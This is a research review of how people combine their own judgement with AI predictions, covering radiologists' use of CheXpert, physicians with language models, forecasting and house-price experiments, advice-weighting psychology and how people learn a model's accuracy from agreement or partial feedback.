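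The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence for double counting. Radiologists' stated probabilities were not well calibrated, and in one check Agarwal and colleagues replaced the unaided ones with the frequencies at which the panel found disease. The version with signal dependence neglect still fitted best, but *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64, which means the radiologists were under-responding to both sources about equally. The claim that they favoured their own opinion over the AI's therefore depends on taking their unaided probabilities literally.

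### Doctor, AI or both

If radiologists use predictions badly, a hospital might do better by showing predictions for only some patients or letting the AI decide some cases alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for a hospital that sees the AI's prediction first and then gives the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. They assumed that a reading costs $10, about what they had paid. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a typical radiologist treats a missed disease as about twice as bad as a false alarm.

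For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy lets the AI decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the policy sends more cases to radiologists, up to about 51%, and in most of those the radiologist works without the AI. When the AI predicts with high confidence that the condition is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who has seen its prediction, but when its prediction is uncertain, the radiologist does better without seeing it. The policy that minimizes the cost of mistakes also saves $4.90 of the $10 reading cost, compared with sending every case to unaided radiologists.

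This is a form of selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. If radiologists were Bayesian, the policy would instead send the uncertain cases to the radiologist and the AI together. The recommendation to keep them apart therefore depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. The calculation also treats each condition separately, although a radiologist who has to read an X-ray for one condition can report on the others with little extra work. It also leaves out what radiologists might infer from being sent a case if they know that the AI has already handled the easy ones.

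### How well the results hold up

The five experts whose opinions served as the standard could be wrong about a patient, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards, including the average opinion of the other participants. The last two columns of the table show how error changed when they added the AI's prediction or the clinical history to the X-ray. Each figure in those columns has a standard error of about 0.004, so a change smaller than about 0.008 could be chance.

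| Standard | Radiologists the AI beats | Effect of AI on error | Effect of history on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Expert panel, clear-cut cases only | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Expert panel, "present" above 30% | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Other participants, with history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

The AI had no clear benefit under any of these standards. Agarwal and colleagues found weak evidence of a benefit when they measured error against the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict. By that measure, the AI reduced error by 0.006, with a standard error of 0.003. The finding that the AI outperforms most radiologists is less robust, because it beats fewer than half of them when their peers set the standard. This matters because letting the AI decide alone is attractive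 only if it is better than most of the people it would replace.

The value of the history is also uncertain. The panel read the histories before giving its verdicts, so participants who saw them had an advantage in matching the panel. After an adjustment for radiologists' poor calibration, the benefit shrinks to 0.002, which could be due to chance. Contextual information is the main argument for keeping a radiologist involved, but in this experiment it reduced the error by a few per cent at most.

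Another objection is that the radiologists were new to this AI, though about 60% had used some AI tool for radiology before and all had studied the 50 examples. In the second design, the AI's effect on error did not change over four sessions. Bonuses for accuracy made no difference either, and participants agreed with the panel as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays. Still, four sessions are a short time compared with years of daily use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Reliance changes with practice, but greater agreement could mean either that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or that they were checking it less closely.

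The model's age is a stronger objection. Agarwal and colleagues describe CheXpert as similar to the commercial products that followed it, but image models have had seven years to improve since 2019. A more accurate AI would not stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice, but it would probably produce a gain where CheXpert produced none, because even a prediction they heavily discount helps more when it is right more often.

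### Which doctors gain

Results varied widely among the radiologists, and 48% of them did better with the AI on the two main conditions. In 2024, Feiyang Yu and colleagues looked for ways to predict which radiologists would benefit, using data from 140 of them. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI was a reliable predictor.

A radiologist who does badly by chance without the AI looks unskilled, and will probably do better on the next reading with or without help. If a researcher uses the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, weak radiologists will therefore seem to benefit most from the AI, even if they don't. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring skill on some patients and improvement on others.

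In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) applied the same precaution to all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of five points. Martin and colleagues had earlier found that lay people with smaller gaps gained more from AI when judging whether people in photographs were over 21.

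The radiologists showed the same pattern. Among those of similar accuracy, a gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra 0.49 percentage points of improvement. Among those with similar gaps, accuracy one standard deviation lower went with an extra 0.69 points. These differences are small in absolute terms, but the average improvement was only 0.52 points, from 90.09% to 90.61%. (Martin counted yes-or-no answers on 15 conditions, many of them rare, which is why accuracy is so high and why the average differs from Agarwal and colleagues' result.)

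The finding about confidence is suggestive at best. Its p-value is 0.026 in the main analysis, but rises above 0.05 when each radiologist counts equally, when Martin uses only the first or only the second design, and when radiologists had the clinical history. The finding concerns only the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. A radiologist who was right 90% of the time and 90% confident on every case would have no gap, but their confidence wouldn't show them when to follow the AI. Martin also tried a measure that compares confidence with accuracy at ten levels of confidence. The association was weaker and not statistically significant, so there is little evidence yet that radiologists benefit from knowing which of their own answers to doubt.

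### Doctors using language models

Trials with language models test much stronger AI, but they usually give the doctor and the model the same written case. The doctors then contribute their medical knowledge and their reading of the case, but have no facts about the patient that the model wasn't given.

Access to AI helped doctors little in an early trial. In this 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that nobody tested the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or a reluctance to abandon a first impression. Doctors may have told the chatbot too little, since some paste in the whole case while others type a short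 query as they would into a search engine. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* compared these approaches using chat logs from two randomised trials and found that none was associated with higher scores.

Newer trials have found clear gains. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, difficult cases with open-ended answers. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions after giving a first answer and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Doctors corrected themselves in 85 of the 178 cases where they had been wrong and GPT-5 was right. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion, but the 69 seem to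 include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so this is weak evidence that the doctors could resist bad advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of resistance. The researchers asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer and the medical sources it cited. Everyone followed this order, so the study was not a randomised trial. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians adopted the model's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the model was wrong. These counts imply that the model was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer.

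Being able to check the sources helped in some cases and hurt in others. Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and physicians may have been more likely to see support in the sources when they already found the answer convincing.

Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), which compared two ways of working with an AI against conventional resources. The results can be put on a common scale by asking how much of the distance between unaided doctors and the AI alone the assisted doctors covered:

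| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

The studies scored different things, so the last column is only a rough guide. In all of them, doctors with a language model did no better than the model alone. How much the model helped doctors varied, and the 2024 trial is the outlier. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that their large gain is partly due to the difficulty of the cases, a control group with no other resources, and suggestions given in a fixed form instead of through a chat.

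The contrast with the radiologists may have a similar explanation. A language model can name a disease the doctor had not thought of, and the doctor can then check it against the facts of the case. A radiologist who sees "30%" can't tell whether the figure reflects something they missed or a shadow they have already considered. No trial has directly compared these two kinds of help. The language models also outperformed the doctors by much more than CheXpert outperformed the radiologists, which made it easier for the doctors to benefit.

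Assisted doctors may have something to add even when they score below the AI. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and they ran a randomised trial with it in April 2026. Each of 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for six patients, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than the plans of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

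Wu and colleagues then calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if they had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's answers alone, so each had included useful steps that the other missed. However, the physicians often asked GPT-5.4 only one short question. With a fuller prompt, it might have suggested many of the steps that only the physicians had thought of.

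## Laboratory experiments that give people information the model lacks

Agarwal and colleagues could show radiologists a patient's history or withhold it, but nobody knows exactly how much a given history should change a diagnosis. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using simpler tasks, in which the researcher withholds some facts from the model and gives them to the participants. In most of these experiments, members of the public forecast a number, such as a product's sales or the price of a house.

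### A constant weight on the algorithm

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products. Participants could see an algorithm's predictions and also had "private information", meaning contextual information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm roughly the same weight however important the private information was for each product. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naive advice weighting, and found that it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

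Suppose a shop manager forecasts weekly sales of ice cream. The algorithm has data on past sales, prices and the season, but not on the festival that will take place outside the shop next week. The manager uses these data less well than the algorithm and always forecasts 20 units too many. The manager also adds 50 units for the festival.

| | Algorithm | Manager alone | Average of the two | Algorithm plus 50 for the festival | Actual sales |
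|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| Festival week | 100 | 170 | 135 | 150 | 160 |

In festival week, the manager's forecast is 70 units above the algorithm's, of which 20 are a mistake and 50 are useful information. Averaging the two forecasts halves both, and the average misses by 10 units in the ordinary week and 25 in festival week. Any other constant weight that reduces one of these errors increases the other. For example, giving the manager's forecast a weight of 80% reduces the festival-week error to 4 units but raises the ordinary-week error to 16. Starting from the algorithm's forecast and adjusting it only for the festival gives an error of 0 in the ordinary week and 10 in festival week.

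The Bayesian formula for combining log-odds also has constant weights, but it doesn't have this problem. The log-odds already reflect how strong a private fact is, so a decisive fact dominates the sum and a trivial one adds almost nothing. But you can't tell from a sales forecast of 170 how much of it is due to the festival.

There is some evidence that people average even when working with probabilities. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. If the AI says "under" three times as often for people under 21 as for people over 21, a Bayesian who hears "under" should lower an estimate of 50% to 25%, but an estimate of 95% only to 86%. Participants instead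 moved further when the AI contradicted an extreme belief than when they had been unsure.

Grether's formula predicted the average responses less well than two models in which people move part of the way towards a belief that fits the recommendation. The pattern appeared even among participants who knew how accurate the AI was. But these participants had no private information, and the AI gave no probabilities, so the experiment supports averaging in general more than it supports naive advice weighting.

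The average weight people give to advice can't show whether they weight it naively. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants each made 32 forecasts and revised them after seeing advice. When the researchers fitted a single weight to all the rounds with each adviser, it was 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert. When the researchers instead averaged how far each participant moved towards the advice, the weights were 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert.

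The two methods would roughly agree if everyone used the same weight in every round. The first method gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the initial forecast, so people may have moved proportionally further in those rounds. Alternatively, participants whose initial forecasts were furthest from the advice may have relied on it more throughout. To detect naive advice weighting, a researcher has to compare the same people's weights in cases where their private information matters and cases where it doesn't.

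### Asking only for the adjustment

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people which facts the algorithm uses, an approach they call feature transparency. This reduced prediction error by 25%, and it worked even when the algorithm's calculations stayed hidden. In a third experiment, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. Error fell by 34%. These results come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the second remedy adds to the first.

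*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* goes further and proposes asking people only how much the algorithm should adjust its prediction for information it lacks, instead of asking them for a forecast. The shop manager would answer "add 50", and the mistake of 20 units would not enter the calculation. The paper proves that, when people make random errors, this method produces more accurate predictions than feeding their full forecasts into the algorithm.

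Both remedies assume that the algorithm interprets the shared information at least as well as the person does. That is plausible for sales records but less so for an X-ray, where a radiologist may notice something the AI missed. Because the AI also has the X-ray, a radiologist who adjusted its prediction only for private information, such as the clinical history, would have to ignore that observation.

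### A photograph that only people saw

Hemmer and colleagues tested information that is harder to describe or quantify than the effect of a festival. In an experiment they first circulated in 2022, participants estimated the listing prices of 15 houses from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The AI, a statistical model trained on thousands of other listings, used the same facts. One group of 48 participants also saw a photograph of each house, and another group of 53 did not. Everyone first gave a price without the AI's help, then saw and adjusted the AI's estimate.

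| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,000 | $201,000 |
| AI alone | $163,000 | $163,000 |
| People with AI | $160,000 | $148,000 |

With the photographs, people assisted by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Without them, assisted people's advantage over the AI was about $3,000 and could have been due to chance. This is direct evidence that having information the AI lacks can help assisted people improve on the AI rather than roughly match it.

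The photograph reduced people's error by $51,000 when they worked alone, but by only $12,000 when they had the AI's estimate. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a large house in an expensive street will often look expensive, and the AI's estimate already uses the size and the street. If participants averaged their own estimates with the AI's, this would also shrink the benefit, because they would use only part of what they had learned from the photograph. Hemmer and colleagues did not calculate an ideal combination, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

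When participants had photographs, always picking whichever estimate was closer to the true price, the participant's or the AI's, would have reduced the average error to $101,000. Participants cut the AI's average error by about $28,000 by moving towards their own estimates where those were better, but lost about $13,000 of that improvement in other cases. Their net improvement of $15,000 was about a quarter of the possible $62,000, though nobody could achieve all of it without knowing the true prices.

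The AI in this experiment was also weak. Its average error was almost a quarter of the average price in the data set, which left plenty of room for a photograph to help. A modern model could be given the photograph too, so participants would have to contribute something else to improve on its predictions.

### Prompts about what the model cannot see

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Kenneth Holstein, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people make better use of facts a model lacks when a prompt points out that it lacks them. They asked 664 people in the US to predict the sale prices of houses from eight facts and a model's prediction. The model had only five of those facts, because the researchers had withheld the heating type, the number of full bathrooms and a rating of the house's material and finish.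 This reduced its accuracy from 81% to 70%. So that participants couldn't succeed by always going higher than the model, the researchers chose houses for which the missing facts should lead people to raise the model's prediction half the time and lower it the other half.

Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each prediction, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. One group received no prompt. Before practising, a second group learned which three facts the model lacked. A third group received the same notice and also saw those facts highlighted for every house.

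| Group | How much closer than the model participants came to the true price |
|---|---|
| No prompt | $17,500 |
| One prompt at the start | $15,600 |
| Prompt at the start and for every house | $20,200 |

All three groups beat the model, but neither kind of prompt improved accuracy by more than chance could explain. Nobody made predictions without the model, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have done as well alone.

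The constant reminders did change how people with a lot of experience browsing homes made their predictions. Without the reminders, these participants tended to rely on their own reading of all eight facts. One ignored the model altogether because they knew it lacked some of the facts. With the reminders, their predictions were much closer to a combination of the model's figure and the three missing facts, which resembles the method that Balakrishnan and colleagues taught. However, the experienced group had only 172 participants across all three conditions, and the apparent gain in accuracy was too uncertain to rely on.

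The single prompt slightly increased error among less experienced people. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it lowered these participants' trust in the model without showing them how to use it better. The evidence for this harm is weak, because the effect only just reached statistical significance and the analysis treated each participant's 12 predictions as independent, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

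Feature transparency reduced error by 25% in the forecasting experiment, but a list of missing facts did little here, possibly because the group with no prompt had already learned what it needed. There were only eight facts to consider, and 12 rounds of feedback showed participants when the model was wrong. Across all groups, 80% of participants said they had taken at least one of the withheld facts into account. That doesn't prove they avoided naive advice weighting, because someone who averages the model's prediction with their own estimate also gives some weight to the number of bathrooms if it influenced their estimate.

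### Advice split by type of input

Researchers can also reveal what a prediction is based on by showing separate predictions from different kinds of material. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did this with used-car listings in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 gave an overall prediction for each car based on the photographs and specifications together. Half of the participants also saw its predictions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Independently of this, half received written explanations.

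The experiment tests whether people can tell good advice from bad when they see which material supports it. Participants had no contextual information, since they saw the same photographs and specifications as the AI. The researchers selected the cars so that the AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether its two partial verdicts agreed or conflicted. Participants therefore couldn't use agreement to judge whether the overall verdict was correct.

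| What participants did | Overall verdict only | With partial verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agreed: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Partial verdicts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Partial verdicts conflicted: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Partial verdicts conflicted: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the partial verdicts made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but only when those verdicts agreed. This reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, and participants became no better at identifying the AI's mistakes. Overall accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 2.2 percentage points. Any gain would have come from participants following an AI that was right more often than they were.

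Accuracy ranged from 62% to 67% across the four groups, compared with 75% for the AI, so participants would have done better by following it every time. They rejected its prediction in 30.5% of cases, and fewer than a third of those rejections corrected an error. More than half would have had to correct an error for participants to beat the AI.

Agreement may have been so persuasive because it looked like independent confirmation, but both partial verdicts came from GPT-5.1 and could share the same mistaken assumptions about car prices. Treating them as two separate opinions would be another form of the double counting found among radiologists, although Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They also note that in real systems a conflict between types of material may well predict errors. Their participants received no feedback, so they could not learn whether it did.

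Feature transparency and split advice both show people something about the model's inputs. A list of the facts an algorithm uses can show people that it lacks a fact they know. With split advice, a used-car buyer may learn that the photographs and the specifications point the same way, but this adds no new fact about the car. This difference may explain why feature transparency improved forecasts while split advice mostly increased reliance, though no experiment has compared them on the same task.

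### What control buys and what it costs

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers can calculate how much weight a fact deserves. Kovach and colleagues describe the usual method in research on how people update their beliefs, in which participants are told exactly how the signals are generated, for example by drawing balls from an urn with known contents. Each problem then has one correct Bayesian answer, and any departure from it is an error. When participants don't know how the signals are generated, as with the radiologists' weights, an apparent error may only reflect a different opinion about the AI.

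Experimenters who control what information the model gets can also tell when using a private fact would be a mistake. In the experiment with prompts, the heating type predicted prices well by itself, but adding it to the model increased accuracy by less than one percentage point because facts the model already had carried most of the same information. A participant who adjusted the model's prediction heavily for heating would have counted that information twice. Holstein and colleagues found no sign of this, perhaps because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, so participants could learn that it rarely mattered. The researchers could look for this error only because their data included the heating type. When a fact is missing from every data set, nobody can check in this way whether the model already accounts for it indirectly.

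The drawback is that the missing facts are artificial. A real developer would not leave out a house's number of bathrooms, because it is easy to record. Models usually lack information that is hard to put in a table, such as how a caller to a child-welfare hotline sounds or how a patient describes their symptoms. People who have to put such impressions into words can shift to criteria that are easier to state but less reliable. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a doctor for a numerical adjustment, even though the method works in theory for a shop manager.

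Real decisions also involve more information and less feedback than these experiments. The hotline workers whom Holstein and colleagues discuss have hundreds of pieces of information available, and many professionals do not learn promptly whether they were right. Participants in the experiments see eight facts and get the correct answer after each practice round, so they can discover the model's gaps for themselves. The experiments may therefore underestimate how useful a reminder of those gaps would be at work.

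Most participants were also untrained. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and professional appraisers, and Holstein and colleagues counted people as experienced if they had spent a lot of time looking at homes online. Professionals might know much better when a fact the model lacks should override its prediction, though in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI predictions helped radiologists no more when they had the clinical history than when they didn't.

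## How people judge a model by what they already know

In the house-price experiments, what people knew about a house affected how they used each prediction. What people know also affects how much they trust a model overall, and they carry that trust or distrust into later cases. A radiologist who sees an AI miss three obvious fractures will probably take its fourth report less seriously, even on an X-ray she finds hard to read herself.

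### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists were studying how people take advice from each other long before AI systems gave any. Their experiments, too, usually compare people's answers before and after the advice. When the answers are numbers, researchers summarise the change as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

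Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth $300,000, sees a model's estimate of $400,000 and settles on $330,000. The buyer has moved $30,000 of the $100,000 between the two estimates, so the weight given to the model's advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the buyer ignored the advice, 0.5 that they averaged the two estimates, and 1 that they adopted the model's. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the buyer's first estimate. If the model's estimate had been $301,000 and the buyer had moved to $302,000 after reconsidering, the weight would be 2.

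People usually give advice too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements. Averaging their own estimate with the adviser's is usually the most successful strategy, but people do so only some of the time. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. If so, people are likely to discount a bare number from a model more than a number that a colleague explains.

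Giving advice a low weight isn't always a mistake, because the best weight depends on how accurate each party is. If both make independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight on advice is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If a buyer's typical error is $60,000 and a model's is $30,000, the best weight on the model's advice is 0.8. If those errors were swapped, it would be 0.2. *Context of advice* notes that in experiments with expert advisers, even an equal weighting discounts the advice when the adviser is more accurate.

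Like the radiologists' weights, the weight on advice doesn't show why someone discounts the advice. A buyer with a weight of 0.3 may have a low opinion of the model or a high opinion of their own ability to judge houses.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported a similar reaction to algorithms, which they called algorithm aversion. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

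In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible if people start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see them make mistakes.

Algorithm appreciation was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who regularly made forecasts. These professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Experts often have good reason to give advice less weight because they know more, but these experts discounted it more than their knowledge justified.

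### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Someone who never learns the right answers can still see whether a model agrees with them, even though they can't see its mistakes directly. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people judge the model by this agreement, particularly on cases where they feel sure of their own answer.

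Lu and Yin asked participants to predict, before and after seeing a model's answer, whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 questions used only cases on which participants in a pilot study had felt confident and at least 80% had given the same answer. The model matched that majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. Everyone then answered the same ten additional questions, which measured how willing they were to follow the model.

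When participants had no information about the model's accuracy, how often it had agreed with them significantly affected how much they relied on it. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants how accurate the model had been on the first 20 questions, either 50% or 80%. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure. A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed and when they disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less after disagreeing with it on cases where they felt sure, but only if most of the agreement had also been on such cases.

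Judging a model by agreement is often sensible. Suppose a person is right on a share *q* of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on a share *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

share of agreement = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

| Person's accuracy on these questions | Agreement with a model that is 80% accurate | Agreement with a model that is 60% accurate |
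|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 48% |

A person who is right 90% of the time will agree more often with the better of two models. It therefore makes sense to compare models on questions where one feels sure, provided that one is more often right when sure. Even then, the comparison takes many questions. Over 20 questions, the person would agree with the better model about 15 times and the worse one about 12, and chance could easily hide that difference.

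A person who compares two models by how often each agrees with their own answers can't learn which is better if they are only guessing, because they will agree with both half the time. If they are confident but wrong more often than right, they will agree more with the worse model. Lu and Yin's first 20 questions included some that most people answered confidently but wrongly, so a model could lose participants' trust by being right.

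Even people who are usually right can choose the less accurate AI if it shares their errors. In the earlier example, a person judges 70% of statements correctly and an AI judges 80% correctly with independent errors, so they agree on 62% of statements. A second AI that made exactly the same mistakes as the person would agree with them on every statement but be right on only 70%. If the person judged by agreement, they would choose the second AI, which could never correct them. Lu and Yin warn that people who don't know their own biases may rely too much on models that share those biases and too little on models that could make up for them.

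### Learning with and without the right answers

People who are told the right answers can judge a model by its record instead of guessing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much that record matters when the adviser is a chatbot that can argue its case. Students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, and against the student's answer on the fifth.

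Students learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The table shows how often students adopted the model's answer to the fifth question, which each student had felt unsure about.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Students learned the answers | Students did not learn the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
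| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who learned the answers relied less on a model with a bad record, though 61% still followed it after four errors in a row. Students who didn't learn the answers were persuaded equally often regardless of the model's record.

Unlike the first two experiments, a third randomly assigned students to learn the answers or not. This time the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who learned the answers, the model persuaded 67% if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Among those who didn't, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

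Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in the model starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first two experiments fit this conclusion, since a good record raised the model's success only from 90% to 95%, while a bad one reduced it from 89% to 61%. But at 90% there was little room for a good record to help. In the third experiment, where students had firm opinions, a good record raised the model's success from 38% to 67%, and a bad one lowered it by about as much, from 48% to 21%. So people seem to gain trust in a model when they first disagree with it and then learn that it has been right.

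Students failed to learn without feedback partly because of the study's design. The researchers chose the four early questions so that each student had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two, and the model agreed with the student on two. Since the students were right only half the time, the 50% row in the agreement table applies to them, and agreement carries no information. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prevented students from judging the model by its agreement with them. People who are usually right when they feel sure might do better.

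Students' own knowledge helped them within a single conversation. In the first two experiments combined, students felt confident on the first question, and the model persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the fifth question, where students felt unsure, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. Without feedback, students noticed some of the errors and rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they still followed both equally on the fifth question.

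### When people see the truth only in some cases

Many professionals get only partial feedback, because they find out the truth only when they act. A doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient had cancer, but one who sends the patient home may never find out. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, presents a mathematical model of how this affects learning.

In the model, a doctor supervises a machine that is either better or worse than she is, and she doesn't know which. For each patient, she forms her own judgement, sees the machine's recommendation and decides whether to order a biopsy. She wants the best decision for that patient, so she never orders a biopsy merely to test the machine. She updates her opinion of the machine by Bayes' rule, but only when a biopsy reveals the correct diagnosis.

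Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The doctor alone would catch 80% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 15% of healthy patients. The two possible machines would produce these results:

| | Better machine | Worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer it flags | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Healthy patients it flags | 90 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
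| Patients it does not flag | 820 | 750 |

If the machine is the better one and the doctor follows it, she orders 180 biopsies, and half of them find no cancer. Each cancer found multiplies her odds that the machine is better by 90/70, or about 1.3. Each false alarm multiplies those odds by 10/20, or one half, because the better machine raises false alarms half as often. One false alarm therefore outweighs two confirmed cancers, and her opinion of the machine falls. She never sees that it correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, which is its main strength.

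Once her opinion of the machine is low enough, she goes back to her own judgement and orders biopsies for the patients she suspects have cancer, including some the machine had cleared. From the results she learns of the machine's correct clearances as well as its misses, and her opinion of it recovers until she follows it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever. With the numbers above, it does so whenever fewer than about 23% of patients have cancer. If the disease is more common than that, she eventually recognises the better machine.

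The doctor can also make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that a worse machine is better. With these numbers, this can happen if more than about 44% of patients have cancer. Most of the machine's flags are then right because so many patients are ill, and she doesn't see the cancers it misses. When the disease is rare, she is certain to discover that the machine is worse.

The doctor avoids both problems if she always acts on her own judgement and notes what the machine recommended. She then always learns eventually which type of machine it is, although her patients don't benefit from a better machine in the meantime. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), an account from the researchers' business school, stresses a consequence for research on algorithm aversion: people may keep overruling a good machine because their work gives them too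 few chances to learn that it is good, rather than because they mistrust machines.

The result depends on the doctor learning nothing from the patients who had no biopsy. In the example, half of the better machine's flags are right, compared with 28% of the worse machine's. A doctor who knew this and kept count would correctly take a 50% success rate as evidence that the machine was the better one. De Véricourt and Gurkan's model therefore describes someone who reacts to each confirmed cancer and each false alarm as it comes. A hospital that kept proper statistics could do better. The model is also not based on data, so it shows how such learning could fail but not how often it does.

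### Confidence in one's own ability

Agreement and partial feedback both lead people to judge a model by their own answers, so people who misjudge themselves also misjudge the model. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade. In the second experiment, the odds that the model would change a student's mind were about a quarter lower for each extra ten points of confidence on a 100-point scale.

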